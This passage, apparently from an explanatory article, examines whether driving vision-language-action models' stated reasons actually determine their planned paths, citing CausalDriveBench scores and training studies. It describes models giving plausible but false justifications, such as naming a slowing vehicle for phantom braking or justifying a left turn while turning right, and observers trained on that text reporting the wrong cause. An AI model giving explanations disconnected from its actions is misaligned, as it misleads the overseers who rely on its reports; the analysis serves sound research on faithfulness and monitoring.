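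A developer could reply that these models need better reasoning, and that a model which understands the scene will also use that understanding to plan. *CausalDriveBench* scored both scene understanding and planning in the same 13 models. Its questions distinguish between three kinds of things: those that currently affect the car (a green light), those that could soon affect it (a pedestrian beside the crosswalk), and those that are merely visible (a parked car on the far side).

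Cosmos-Reason-2 answered the most questions correctly, at 70.6%, where guessing would give 45.8%. UniDrive-VLA answered only 54.9% correctly but had the lowest error in predicting the recorded path, at 0.68 m, compared with 1.79 m for Cosmos-Reason-2. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and path error was −0.1.

With so few models, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so it doesn't establish that the two abilities are unrelated. The correlation also compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether any one model's plans depend on the reasons it gives. They might or might not, however well the model answers questions.

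*CausalDriveBench* also asked the models to plan for a changed scene, such as one where the light is red, and measured how far the planned path was from a reference path. On questions about a future change, the average error was 4.46 m. Some of this error may not come from poor reasoning, because a car can often respond safely in more than one way and the test accepts only one reference path. WiseAD did well on these questions, with an error of 1.97 m, and the researchers describe its responses as proportionate to the changes. But it answered only 39.4% of the questions about causes correctly, which is below chance.

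### Training the text and the path to agree

Several developers have tried to build the link between text and path into training. According to *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo-R1 uses reasoning examples tied to driving decisions, and Counterfactual-VLA revises its intended manoeuvre before it outputs a path. Such a system's text and path can agree because both depend on the images, so showing that they usually agree on ordinary scenes provides the same kind of evidence as an observer's fit.

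The evidence so far does not suggest that this training has solved the problem. Manalu and colleagues found weak coupling in four models, including both Alpamayo models, one of which had received additional reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate positions, accurate speeds and correctly formatted output. Their model's scores fell slightly, to 92.25 and 91.74. But none of those rewards depended on whether the path followed from the text, so this was not a strong test of whether reinforcement learning can connect them.

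Rewards that tie a model's reasoning to ordinary driving paths may also make it worse at answering questions about causes. In *CausalDriveBench*, models trained with such rewards had the largest losses on these questions. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model with the same language backbone. Some of that gap could come from the answer format, because the researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong, and a model trained to write one sentence about its driving may be bad at answering "yes" or "no".

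It could help to change the text during training, compare the model's path before and after the change, and reward the model for responding appropriately. This would make the text more faithful, but a model that follows its text too readily might also drive into a pedestrian because of one badly written sentence.

### Observers trained on stated reasons

Text from a driving model seems well suited to training an observer because it is already in words, comes with every frame, and doesn't require computing gradients. An engineer might extract a few phrases from each text, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "lead vehicle slowing", and train a decision tree to predict the car's action from them. The tree could fit very well on ordinary drives, since people and models both tend to mention pedestrians when a car is slowing for one.

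If the text doesn't influence the path, this tree explains the wrong thing. In Song and colleagues' scenes with a mirrored history, it would predict a left turn from a justification for turning left, but the car would turn right. Phantom braking is also likely to be a problem because, like a network trained on annotators' sentences, the model may give a familiar reason for it, such as a slowing vehicle. The tree would then report that reason as the cause.

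The engineer can still use the text as she would an attribution map, to decide what to edit. If the text mentions a slowing vehicle, she removes that vehicle from the scene. If the scene has no such vehicle, the stated reason is false. She should train the observer on the policy's inputs and on its paths before and after such edits. She could then add the text as an extra input and test whether it helps the observer predict how the path changes under kinds of edits that were not in its training data.
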